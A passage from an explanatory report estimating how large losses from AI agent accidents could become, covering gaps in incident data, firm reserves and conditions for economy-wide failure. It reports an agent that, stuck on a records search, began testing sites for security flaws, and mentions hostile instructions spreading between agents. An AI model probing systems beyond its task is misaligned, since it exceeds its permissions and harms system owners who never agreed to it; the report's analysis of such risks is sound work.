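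### Gaps in the evidence

The best-known cases are well known because they were large or strange, so they can exaggerate the loss from an ordinary agent accident, in which somebody may lose an afternoon's work. They can also understate the worst possible loss, because the record is short and probably doesn't include the largest accidents that could happen.

To estimate how often agents cause accidents, researchers would also need to know how many tasks end without one. AI companies hold most of that information. AIUC instead combined public data into one index of AI incidents and another of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year, while use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years, but the number of incidents roughly quadrupled. AIUC warns that the data are noisy and that the incident index mixes very different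 events.

Even a large number of incidents, such as the tens of thousands of test episodes under review, may not mean much damage. *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in many of the newly disclosed cases, agents had accessed databases and websites that were already public. One agent, asked to find Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s, ran into obstacles and began testing for security flaws. The agent's behaviour is worrying, but it would add little or nothing to total losses.

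These cases offer few precedents for physical harm. Stuxnet was designed to damage machinery and did. Slammer and CrowdStrike's file disrupted emergency services and hospitals, but there is no reliable count of any resulting injuries. Trout and colleagues expect agents to move into vehicles, factories and buildings. The cost of a deleted database is no guide to the harm an accident in those settings could cause, because injuries can't be reversed by restoring a backup.

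### Conditions for small, firm-sized and economy-wide accidents

An accident stays small, even with a careless agent, when the agent can reach only one or two systems, the owner can undo what it did, and few outsiders depend on the result.

An accident can ruin a firm when an agent can spend money, delete data along with its backups, or stop the firm's main service, and no automatic limit applies. How quickly the firm must notice depends on its reserves and the rate of loss. A firm with $10 million in reserve could survive losing $5,000 a minute for 33 hours, but $1 million a minute for only ten minutes. Losing other people's private data can cost more than the firm owns, in which case the victims bear the rest of the loss.

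For direct losses to reach the scale of an economy, several things have to go wrong together:

- Many firms depend on the same model, tool or cloud service and can't quickly switch to another.
- One cause makes their agents fail before anyone can withdraw the faulty part.
- The agents have access to something expensive at most of those firms.
- The firms can't recover quickly, because the data are gone or because they all need the same technicians.

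The CrowdStrike accident met the first two conditions and part of the others, but most of the affected computers kept their data. Companies that use AI agents already depend on a few suppliers, and they are giving agents wider access. A shared cause is also plausible. Trout and colleagues mention a flaw that affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce, and hostile instructions that can pass from one agent to another. Researchers found most such weaknesses before anyone exploited them on a large scale, and as of July 2026 no attack that could hit all agents at once had caused a major loss.

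An economy-wide accident might also happen without a shared fault. Agents at different companies could react to each other, as trading programs do in a stock-market crash, even if each works as its owner intended. Stopping one company's agent might then do little, and a limit on each agent's spending would not necessarily limit the total. Trout and colleagues think no more than 50 people in the world study such failures full-time.
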